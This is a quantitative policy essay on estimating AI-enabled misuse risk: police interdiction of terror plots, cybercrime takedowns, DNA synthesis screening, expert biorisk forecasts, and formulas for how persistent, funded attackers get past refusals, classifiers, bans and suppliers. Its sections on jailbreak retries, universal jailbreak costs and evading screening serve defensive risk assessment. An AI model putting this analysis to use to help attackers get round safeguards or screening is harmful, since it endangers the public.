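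If the police find people at a fixed rate per day, the delay from safeguards gives them more time to catch someone. In the worked example on delay, with a detection rate of 0.1 per month, the chance of staying uncaught is 0.51 for the 200 days without AI, 0.82 for the 60 days with an unprotected AI system and 0.72 for the 100 days with safeguards. Using these separate chances, the uplift with safeguards is 0.18 successes a year, compared with 0.11 if an analyst uses 0.51 throughout. But the safeguards remove about half of the uplift when the chances are separate, compared with 45% when 0.51 is used throughout.

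When attackers are very fast, it may make sense to employ fewer agents. In *Optimal control of a terror queue*, Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) weighed the cost of agents against the damage from attacks. They found that a government should deploy many agents against moderately efficient terrorists but relatively few against highly efficient ones, because agents achieve little against them.

### What records of foiled plots leave out

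The 80% figure is a share of the plots that ended in an arrest or an attack. Kaplan excludes plots that were abandoned, which leave no record. A risk model needs the share of otherwise viable plots that the police stop, which differs from 80% if many of the arrested people would have given up or failed. Attacks that were not interdicted could also fail. The seven plots that Kaplan counts as not interdicted include those of the shoe bomber, the underwear bomber and the Times Square car bomber, none of whose bombs went off.

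Informants create a larger problem. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, built a database of American terrorism prosecutions. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports that 317 of the database's 580 cases involved an informant or undercover agent, and that most of those showed signs of entrapment. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Can Terrorists be Scared Straight?*, counted 21 disrupted plots to do damage in the United States since 2010, 15 of which involved undercover operatives. The Intercept (2025) found signs of the same practice in court documents on an alleged plot in Southern California in December 2025.

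Kaplan's 30 dated plots include the plan to bomb synagogues in the Bronx and shoot down military planes. The judge in that case called the men "utterly inept" and said there would have been no crime if the government had not instigated it. She also thought they were "prepared to do real violence", so the FBI did not simply invent the case. Estimates of how common such plots are depend on what counts as informant involvement. A Human Rights Watch report covered by the Taipei Times (2014) found that informants played an active role in about 30% of post-9/11 terrorism cases, while 55% of cases in the newer database involved an informant at all. Convictions don't show whether a plot would have existed without the government, since the entrapment defence has usually failed in court (Norris, 2019).

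A risk estimate depends on how many of the 28 arrests stopped something that would otherwise have happened. If 15 of them (a little over half, as in the database) were plots that would have gone nowhere without the informant, the police stopped 13 of 20 real plots, or 65%. The odds of interdiction are then below 2 to 1, and doubling the agents would raise the rate to 79%. The 65% is probably too low, because an informant's presence doesn't show that a suspect was harmless. Some interdictions are also missing from the 28. Mueller and Stewart cite an FBI claim that for every would-be terrorist in an explicit terrorism case, the FBI has three others arrested or detained on minor charges.

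Official totals are even less suitable for estimating interdiction rates. A Fox Baltimore report, *FBI says US disrupted 640 terror plots last year as threats intensify* (2026), gives a total of 640 for 2025, about 180 times the yearly number of plots in Kaplan's study. The FBI counts any "interruption or inhibition of a threat actor" as a disruption, including early interventions. Counting all 640 as foiled plots, alongside a hypothetical five attacks, would give an interdiction rate of 99%.

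The records contain almost nothing on biological weapons. None of Kaplan's 30 dated plots involved one, and the closest was a plan for a radioactive "dirty bomb". Even if the police had caught three biological plots out of three, that would be weak evidence of a high interdiction rate, because a true rate of 37% would still produce that record one time in twenty. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that no plots are hidden. With no attacks in ten years, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 0.3 a year. If a plot takes two years to finish, there could be an average of 0.6 hidden plots at any time that would succeed if nobody found them.

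Applying the rate for bombings and shootings to biological attacks assumes that laboratory work exposes an attacker about as much as buying guns or talking to an informant does. A lone person working quietly at home might be much harder to find, but would probably also need longer, which gives the police more time. Nobody has data to show which effect is larger, so any interdiction rate for biological attacks is a judgement, and it should not be treated as precise because it is based on the 80% figure.

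### Cybercrime

Police seem much less likely to stop a cybercrime before it is finished. Suppose criminals need two days to break into a company and steal its data, and the police would need 90 days on average to find them. The chance that the police get there first is (1/90) / (1/90 + 1/2), or about 2%. If AI cut the attack to one day, the chance would fall to about 1%, but the number of successful attacks would rise by only about 1%, because the police would have stopped so few anyway. The data theft from a software company in Anthropic's collection of misuse cases fits this pattern, since it took only hours.

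A company's own security staff have to stop an attack in progress, because police usually act later. Hackers disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025. In July, the National Crime Agency arrested four people over the attacks on it and two other retailers, by which time the company had estimated its losses at about £300 million. Those suspects were in Britain, while other offenders live in countries that won't extradite them. In May 2025 an international police operation called Endgame took about 300 servers offline and obtained arrest warrants for 20 suspects, but a warrant for someone in such a country may never lead to an arrest.

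The effects of takedowns can be short-lived. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies took action against about 2,300 internet domains behind Lumma, a program that criminals rent to steal passwords, but its operators had largely restored the service within weeks. A risk model should represent such a takedown as a reduction in the number of attempted attacks. If a gang loses six weeks of a year, attacks fall by about 12%, provided the gang doesn't catch up afterwards and its customers don't switch to a rival.

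Arrests also work mostly by reducing the number of attempts, because they end criminal careers. A gang that makes 50 attacks a year and faces an arrest rate of 0.25 per year will make 200 attacks on average before the police catch it. Doubling the arrest rate halves that total, which is a large benefit even though the police stop hardly any individual attack. If an AI system then lets the gang attack twice as often, the total returns to 200. The passage probability of each attack stays above 99% in all three cases, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that arrests have no effect.

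### Deterrence

Fear of capture also reduces the number of attempts. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) calculates how many agents a government should employ, first without and then with attackers responding to the government's choice. In the first calculation, the government adds agents until one more would cost more than the attacks that agent would prevent. With American figures and the 80% interdiction rate, this comes to 2,080 agents. The FBI had 2,398 special agents working on counterterrorism in 2004.

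In the second part, attackers choose how many plots to launch, expecting the government to respond with its best staffing level. They therefore take into account that more plots will bring more agents and raise the odds of detection. By Kaplan's proportional rule, if those odds grow in proportion to the number of agents and each agent costs the same, the cheapest policy lets successful attacks grow with the square root of the number of plots. If plots doubled, the government would hire about 50% more agents, interdiction would rise from 80% to 86%, and successful attacks would increase by 41%. In the queue example, by contrast, a surge lowered interdiction because the number of agents was fixed. Both results can hold because a government needs time to recruit and train agents, and attackers benefit from the congestion until it has done so.

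Attackers can play this game only if they choose the total number of plots, as a group such as Hamas might. But Kaplan's 2012 paper describes most American jihadist plots as the work of disaffected individuals who plotted independently, and none of them would consider how his own plot affects FBI recruitment.

A lone attacker may still weigh his own chances. Suppose he gains G from a successful attack and loses L if the police catch him. The attempt is worthwhile to him only if G/L is greater than the odds of interdiction, so at odds of 4 to 1 he must value success at more than four times the loss. If AI halves the length of his plot and the odds fall to 2 to 1, the threshold falls to twice the loss. Suppose ten people a year would make an attempt at the first threshold and 15 at the second. The chance of getting past the police rises from 20% to 33%, so the expected number who get through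 rises from two to five. An estimate that kept attempts at ten would give 3.3 instead of five.

The calculation assumes that attackers know the odds, and many of them probably don't. Mueller and Stewart propose making the risk obvious with an open visit from the FBI, as the Secret Service does with people who rant about killing the president. They knew of only one person arrested for terrorism after such a visit, a 20-year-old Kansas man who went on to try to arm a fake bomb supplied by the FBI outside an army base. They take this as a sign of near-total success, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because most people who rant online would never have attacked anyone, and nobody has compared those the FBI visited with similar people it left alone. They also acknowledge that a warning could make someone act more quickly and carefully, which would worsen the police's odds of stopping the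 people it failed to deter.

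## Controls on materials and equipment

An attacker who avoids the police may still lack the materials and equipment his plan requires. Someone with instructions for producing a pathogen also needs the starting material, the equipment and somewhere to work before they can do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts. Several stressed that AI's effect on what people can do is hard to estimate when it depends on equipment, materials and hands-on knowledge as well as information.

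Controls on materials also hinder attackers who use no AI and can therefore reduce risk below the baseline, which safeguards can't do. Fraud and ransomware need no controlled materials, so estimates of those harms don't include a term for such controls.

The Australia Group, an informal group of dozens of countries, coordinates export controls on materials and technologies that could be used for biological or chemical weapons, according to Big Think. The Belfer Center lists a proposal for a US licensing regime that would require buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment to get approval before purchase and register ownership. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed control and the one with the most quantitative data.

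### What screening checks and who requires it

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as text. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want such a sequence, as many vaccine researchers do. The software is fairly cheap, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), but skilled staff have to review flagged or ambiguous orders, and their time costs more.

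In the United States, screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids was voluntary for suppliers for years. A 2024 White House framework tied screening to federal research funding. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told federally funded life scientists that from 26 April 2025 they would probably have to check that their supplier complied. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement, which arrived 15 months late. In the meantime, the old framework was due to tighten on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had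 not appeared.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. With limited exceptions, benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

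The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both markets may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biologists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but saw further limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only to newly sold synthesisers and only in the United States, and that synthesis is not the only way to obtain dangerous DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for the work.

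Congress could close the gap in private purchases. S. 3741, a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Signatories of a June 2026 open letter also asked for a mandatory rule. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier called a regulation without audits or consequences "a voluntary guideline wearing a government-issued name tag". The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Union has proposed safeguards in its Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US rules to spread abroad mainly because foreign suppliers want American customers.

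### Coverage and sensitivity among suppliers

A risk estimate needs both the coverage of screening (the share of suppliers that screen) and its sensitivity (the share of bad orders that those suppliers catch). People often confuse the two. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 95% of bad orders (invented figures). Screening then stops a buyer who picks a supplier at random 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time, but it never stops a buyer who has found a supplier that doesn't screen.

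The estimate therefore depends on what buyers know. The table uses the first section's example with AI safeguards but changes the 0.5 chance of getting the materials, assuming that screening is the only obstacle.

| Attackers who know of a supplier that doesn't screen | Chance of getting the materials | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.38 |

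Better software would barely change the result in the middle row. If sensitivity rose from 95% to 99%, the chance of getting the materials would fall from 0.62 to 0.60. If coverage rose from 80% to 95% instead, and half the attackers could still find a gap, it would fall to 0.55. The larger gain would come from reducing the number of attackers who know where the gaps are.

That is an explicit aim of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives four targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth target is "strategic ambiguity", which means that a bad actor should not be able to tell easily which providers might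 let an order through. In the table, this ambiguity keeps attackers in the top row. Certification partly undermines it, because honest customers have to know which suppliers qualify.

If the 90% effectiveness target applies to the providers that screen, meeting both it and the coverage target would stop about 72% of orders placed at random. Even that figure depends on how orders are spread among suppliers, which a count of companies doesn't show. The fifth that don't screen might handle 5% of all orders or half of them. If attackers' orders followed the same pattern, screening with 95% sensitivity would stop 90% of them in the first case and 48% in the second.

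Screening can also expose an attacker. Someone who has a 24% chance of getting past a random supplier, and who tries a second supplier after a refusal, has a 42% chance of getting past at least one. If half of all refusals led the police to the attacker before the second try, the chance would be 33%. Under the November policy, the verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which makes the 33% calculation more relevant. These reports will also add to the false leads that investigators have to follow.

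There is little evidence on the sensitivity of screening. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested whether Anthropic's 2025 models could design DNA that would both produce a pathogen and pass screening. Each design did only one of the two. SecureBio published too little about the test to derive a rate, and later models may do better. NIST is now supposed to test screeners and suppliers itself instead of relying on self-attestation, as before. Its results could replace the invented 95%, but only for certified suppliers and the kinds of order tested. They would not reduce the uncertainty in the coverage figure.

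### What experts expect screening and safeguards to do together

Some estimates of biological weapons risk are based on expert judgments of the overall risk instead of assessments of individual barriers. In the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that likelihood would change under 13 scenarios for the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), and under several protective measures.

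| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The Institute describes the generalists' answers to the capability scenarios as similar. The survey combines the likelihood of an attempt and its chance of success in one figure, and it counts only events that kill at least 100,000 people. An annual risk of 0.3% therefore implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.25% implies at least 1,250.

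The mitigated risk of 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% above it, not with the 1.5% that also appears in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Relative to a baseline of 0.3%, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk before the measures and 0.10 after them. The measures therefore remove 0.85 points, which is 89% of the risk added by AI and 68% of the total risk.

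The 89% is calculated as if 0.3% were the risk without AI. The experts' 0.3% is not exactly that, because it is a forecast for 2028 that includes some chance of AI having these abilities by then. If that chance were 10%, the risk in 2028 without these abilities would be about 0.19%, and the measures would remove about 80% of the uplift. Mandatory screening would also hinder attackers who use no AI. If screening alone cut the 0.3% to 0.2%, the uplift remaining under both measures would be 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, and the measures would remove 79% of the uplift.

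Medians cause a different problem. Suppose three experts give the following risks without the AI capability, with it, and with it plus the measures:

- 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.04%
- 0.3%, 1.25% and 0.4%
- 1%, 10% and 8%

The medians are the survey's own, and they imply that the measures remove 89% of the uplift. But two of the three hypothetical experts think the measures remove only about a quarter of it. The real experts probably disagreed less neatly, but a share calculated from three separate medians needn't match what a typical expert believes.

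### Can the two measures be separated?

The 0.4% is a joint figure, so it can't show how much of the reduction comes from screening. The first section's formula shows how many divisions fit it. Let s be the share of AI uplift that gets past the AI safeguards, and c the share of risk that remains after screening. Then

c × (0.3 + s × 0.95) = 0.4

| Share of risk left by screening (c) | Share of uplift left by safeguards (s) | Risk with screening only | Risk with safeguards only |
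|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.25% | 0.40% |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63% | 0.80% |
| 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.40% | 1.25% |

The top row, where screening has no effect, and the bottom row, where the AI safeguards have no effect, are both consistent with the median expert's estimates. The bottom row is less plausible, because screening can't prevent laboratory accidents or stop a state that makes its own DNA, but the range of possible splits is still wide. An analyst who attributes the whole fall from 1.25% to 0.4% to screening, and then multiplies by a separate term for safeguards, counts the safeguards twice.

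The measures in the scenario were also stronger than anything in force. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, frontier models would have to be proprietary, with no public weights, and protected against jailbreaks. All major economies would also require suppliers to screen both customers and orders. The US policy of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal money, so an estimate of today's risk should not use 0.4%.

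### Novices who were given the materials

Forecasts of this kind are almost impossible to check against events. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely if the annual risk were 0.3% and 86% likely if it were 1.5%, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The Institute could check the narrower question of whether forecasters can predict how much LLMs help beginners in a laboratory.

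Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs, some without biosecurity safeguards. Participants received all the materials they needed and minimal instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 6.6% of the internet group completed all three, against 5.2% of the LLM group. The difference was not statistically significant.

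Those percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about three quarters to nearly a threefold rise. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold benefit from the models of mid-2025 and weak evidence against a doubling. It is less informative about newer models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. If the novices were held back by wrong answers as well as by poor manual skill, models that make fewer mistakes could help more.

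The trial measures the chance of success given that the attacker already has the materials, which is the right kind of input for a risk model built as a chain of barriers. But people who get past screening are probably more skilled than the trial's novices. Multiplying the trial's success rate by an average chance of getting the materials would therefore understate the risk, as in the first section's example of trained and untrained attackers.

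### How good the forecasters were

Before the results came out, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

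The superforecasters did best, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, even though the virologists knew the laboratory work. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. None of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level, although the ordering held in more than three quarters of their resampled datasets.

The ranking also depends on which quantity the risk model uses. The superforecasters were clearly closest on success rates. The virologists' medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 1.3, and the superforecasters' imply a multiplier of 2, while the trial found 0.8. A risk model that takes its baseline from elsewhere and uses expert estimates only for the multiplier would have been slightly more accurate with the virologists' estimates. Everyone predicted that LLMs would help, and no median was close to the LLM group's actual success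 rate.

In the 2025 survey, experts instead underestimated AI. Most participants thought it would not match the top virology team on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Experts have therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much written knowledge would help in the lab, so a modeller can't correct for both errors with a single adjustment.

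The virology result also raises a question about the 1.5% forecast. Its condition has been met, so if the forecast is taken literally, the median expert should now put the annual risk near 1.5%. Yet the later survey, which began after August 2025, produced a median of 0.3% before its respondents learned the trial's results. The respondents were different people, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the median. The most likely explanation is that people asked about a hypothetical test score overestimate how much the actual score would change their minds. If so, the 2025 survey's estimate of uplift is also too high, and its estimate of how much the protective measures reduce risk may be too.

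After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave somewhat lower forecasts, with a median that fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These shifts were much smaller than the spread in the first round, when a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The range narrowed in the second round, but respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

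The Institute also asked for estimates of outbreak risk given different results in a future trial. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These estimates lie close to a straight line, 0.2% plus 0.02 points for every percentage point of novice success. On that reading, about two thirds of the risk at today's success rate doesn't depend on novices' skill and would come from trained people, states and accidents. The survey counts accidents as "human-caused", but a misuse estimate should leave them out, and neither AI safeguards nor DNA screening does much about them.

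Respondents expected the LLM group's success rate to be 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that respondents had just overestimated the same quantity by a factor of five.

Expert judgement is still the only source for some of these terms, and the check gives reasons to use it with wide ranges and to include people with a forecasting record. But the trial tested forecasts about laboratory skill, and nobody has tested the forecasts about screening, which a term for materials would rely on. NIST's planned tests of suppliers would make that possible if the same forecasters first predicted the share of orders that would be caught.

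## How persistence and resources change the odds

An attacker whom a classifier blocks or a supplier turns down can often try again. Tests of barriers tend to produce rates per try, so a risk model has to convert them into the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

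1 − (1 − p)^n

A barrier that stops 95% of attempts (p = 0.05) lets through 40% of attackers who try ten times, 92% of those who try 50 times, and eventually everyone who can try without limit.

### Adding a risk of capture

The formula assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed try carries a chance c of capture, which ends the attempt. An attacker who fails without being captured is back where he started, so his chance of eventual success, S, satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)S. This gives

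S = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

The formula has the same form as the one for the race between plotters and police, but counts tries instead of days. If each try has a 5% chance of succeeding (p = 0.05), the chance of succeeding before being detected (S) is 72% when each failed try has a 2% chance of detection (c = 0.02) and 21% when it has a 20% chance (c = 0.2).

Without any risk of capture, the refusal rate determines only how long a patient attacker needs, and in that sense capture matters more. Once there is some risk, dividing the chance that an attempt gets past refusal (p) by some factor has almost the same effect as multiplying the chance of capture (c) by that factor. If the attacker's overall chance of success (S) is 72%, halving p lowers it to 56% and doubling c lowers it to 57%. But refusal and capture rates are not equally easy to change. Raising c from 0.02 to 0.2 does about as much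 as raising the refusal rate from 95% to 99.5%, and a classifier that strict would probably block many more innocent users.

A ban counts as capture only if the attacker can't return. If one failed try in ten leads to a ban, and one ban in five is final, c is 0.02. If every ban were final, c would be 0.1 and S would fall from 72% to 34%. Police who don't hear about failed tries add very little. With the earlier rate of 0.1 detections a month and one try a day, c is about 0.003, and 94% of attackers get past the barrier before the police find them. (This assumes a fixed risk of detection per day, whereas Kaplan ties it to the attacker's activity.)

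An attacker may also need to succeed more than once. If he needs five successes, and each requires a new search, his chance of getting all five is S⁵, which is 20% when c is 0.02 and 0.04% when c is 0.2. A universal jailbreak would reduce the five searches to one.

### What a budget buys

An attacker with a limited budget has to stop after some number of tries, n. His chance of success is then

S × (1 − [(1 − p)(1 − c)]^n)

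The term in square brackets is the chance that a try fails without leading to capture. These are the results for p = 0.05.

| Chance of capture after a failed try | 10 tries | 50 tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 70% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 21% | 21% |

In the bottom row, extra tries add almost nothing, because few attackers are still free to use them. This reduces how much an attacker gains from having money. Suppose a try costs $5,000 (an invented price), so that a novice with $30,000 can afford six and an organised group with $1 million can afford 200. With no risk of capture, the novice gets through 26% of the time and the group almost always does. If c is 0.2, the novice gets through 17% of the time and the group 21%.

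Raising the price of each try works well against attackers with little money. At $500 a try, the novice could afford 60 tries and would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### Attackers who never get through

The retry formula can badly overstate the risk because it assumes that every attacker has the same chance of success on each try. Suppose half of all attackers pass a barrier on 10% of their tries and the other half can never pass it. The average pass rate is 5%, which the formula turns into a 92% chance of passing within 50 tries, but only 50% of attackers would get through.

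The two cases look identical when each tester gets one try, but differ on later tries. If everyone has the same 5% chance on each try, the pass rate among those still trying stays at 5%. In the mixed group it falls to 1.1% by the 21st try, because the capable people succeed and leave. A developer could check which case it is in by recording how many tries each tester made, at least up to the number of tries in the test.

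Published figures often don't show how much additional tries would help. The International AI Safety Report found that attacks on AI safeguards worked about half the time with ten tries. If each try had an independent 6.7% chance of success, 50 tries would succeed 97% of the time. But the ten-try result would be the same if half of the attacks succeeded within a few tries and the rest were hopeless, and then 50 tries would still succeed about half the time.

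Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker's chance is 1% on his first try and rises by one percentage point with each further try, he gets through within ten tries 43% of the time. An analyst who measured only first tries and assumed the chance stayed at 1% would expect 10%.

### Who is left after each barrier

As the first section showed, multiplying average pass rates understates the risk when some attackers are better than others, and the error grows with each barrier. Suppose 90 novices pass each barrier 10% of the time and 10 experts pass each one 90% of the time, for an average of 18%. Then 9% of attackers get past two barriers, but multiplying the averages gives 3%. With a third barrier, the true figure is 7.4% and the product of the averages is 0.6%.

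Barriers that work well on novices add little once earlier barriers have stopped the novices. The third barrier would stop 82% of all actors if it came first, but it stops only 18% of those who get past the first two.

The same mistake can exaggerate what AI adds. Suppose an AI system raises the novices' pass rate at the first barrier from 10% to 50% and leaves everything else unchanged. The share of attackers who get past both barriers rises from 9% to 12.6%. Multiplying the average pass rates gives 3.2% before and 9.7% after. Both figures are too low, and the AI system appears to triple the risk when it actually raises it by 40%.

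Retries can undo the barriers' selection for skilled attackers. A novice who passes a barrier 10% of the time has an 88% chance of getting past it if he can try 20 times without penalty. With 20 tries at each of the two barriers, 79 of the 100 attackers get past both, and most of them are novices.

### Novices, organised groups and states

The table shows how I would expect each term in an estimate to move as attackers gain money and people.

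| Term | Lone novice | Organised group | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past refusals and classifiers | Delay makes many give up | Delay matters little | Delay matters little | Some evidence on patience and prices |
| Returning after a ban | Few spare accounts | Many accounts | Many accounts | Evidence from companies, otherwise judgement |
| Succeeding without the guarded model | Unlikely | Can recruit experts | Has its own experts | Some evidence for groups, judgement for states |
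| Escaping police and intelligence services | Little to find | More people and activity to find | Safe at home, exposed abroad | Judgement, with evidence on both sides |
| Getting materials | Depends on finding a lax supplier | Can afford a longer search | May make its own | Judgement, with evidence against for groups |

The evidence of patience is fairly strong for al-Qaeda. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) quotes the 9/11 Commission's finding that the group had tried to acquire or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years. In the delay model, 40 extra days make 36% of attackers give up if they are willing to spend 90 days on average, but only 1% if the average is ten years.

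A larger budget also makes jailbreaks easier to afford. The AI Security Leaderboard's lower bound for the cost of some universal jailbreaks is $14,200, which is nearly half of a novice's $30,000 budget but only 1.4% of a $1 million budget. Funded organisations can also get around account bans, as companies did when they copied Claude's answers through thousands of accounts, but nobody has shown that a terrorist group could do the same.

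A group with money can also turn to human experts instead of an AI system. Allison describes a meeting in Afghanistan at which Osama bin Laden and his deputy discussed nuclear weapons with two Pakistani nuclear scientists. A group that can consult such people loses less when an AI system refuses to answer. Clymer and colleagues go further in their safety case, which includes the claim that the AI assistant poses the relevant kind of risk only by helping novices. A developer would have to defend that claim separately. It looks doubtful for cybercrime, since AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones in the nine cybercrime models built by Murray and colleagues.

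Policing is the factor that could lower a stronger attacker's odds, because a larger group and a longer project give intelligence services more to find. If each participant risks exposing the project at a constant rate of 10% a year (an invented figure), one person working for two years has an 82% chance of staying hidden, while 19 people working for one year have a 15% chance. *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn's 2008 testimony to the US Senate, cites a published bomb-making scenario with 19 people, probably more than some crude designs require. Five people working for one year would have a 61% chance of staying hidden.

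The best-known counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Allison, it had $1 billion and a 12-acre chemical weapons factory, yet intelligence officials later testified that nobody had been paying attention to it, and a large group is easier for police to detect only if someone is looking.

Historically, money has not always been enough to obtain weapons material. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried and failed to buy nuclear material on the black market (Downes and Hobbs, 2017, *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*). Attackers also do not always find the weakest point. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) was puzzled that there was no confirmed case of terrorist outsiders attacking a site to steal potential bomb material, even though some research reactors that held it had only a night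 watchman and a chain-link fence. He suggests that terrorists may not know which sites hold the material, or may expect an open theft to set off an intense search. DNA is far easier to buy than highly enriched uranium, so these cases may be a poor guide to biological attacks.

An invented example shows how the terms combine. The novice has the values from the first section. The organised group gets past the safeguards 90% of the time. Before accounting for policing and access to materials, its chance of success is 10% with AI and 6% without. It escapes the police 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the novice, and gets the materials 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the novice.

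| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Lone novice | Organised group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0.10% | 0.96% |
| AI system with safeguards | 0.19% | 1.54% |
| AI system without safeguards | 0.40% | 1.60% |

The safeguards remove 70% of the uplift for the novice and 10% for the group. An attempt by the group is about eight times as likely to succeed as one by the novice, even though the police are twice as good at stopping it. Halving the group's chance of escaping the police would cut its success rate by 0.77 percentage points, while perfect safeguards would cut it by 0.58.

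### Twenty hurdles for one attempt

In an older estimate of nuclear terrorism, the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 steps that terrorists would have to complete in what he considered the most likely scenario. Allison quotes his conclusion that the chance of success is "worse than one in a million", and Downes and Hobbs attribute to him a figure of one in three billion. Multiplying the probabilities of 20 independent steps gives roughly these figures. If each step has a one in two chance of success, the product is one in 1,048,576, and if each has a one in three chance, it is about one in 3.5 billion.

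Allison objects that Mueller misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment. Any group trying to get the material has already completed some of the steps, and others are unnecessary, such as having a technical team waiting in the target country. At even odds, each step removed doubles the chance of success. Removing five steps makes the chance one in 33,000 and removing ten makes it one in 1,000, so the objection is correct, but the risk is still small.

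The assumption that a single failure ends the attempt does more to lower the figure. This table keeps all 20 hurdles at a 50% chance of success per try and changes what happens after a failure.

| After a failure | Chance of clearing one hurdle | Chance of clearing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 50% | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| One more try | 75% | 1 in 315 |
| Two more tries | 87.5% | 1 in 14 |
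| Unlimited tries, 50% risk of capture each time | 67% | 1 in 3,300 |
| Unlimited tries, 20% risk of capture each time | 83% | 1 in 38 |

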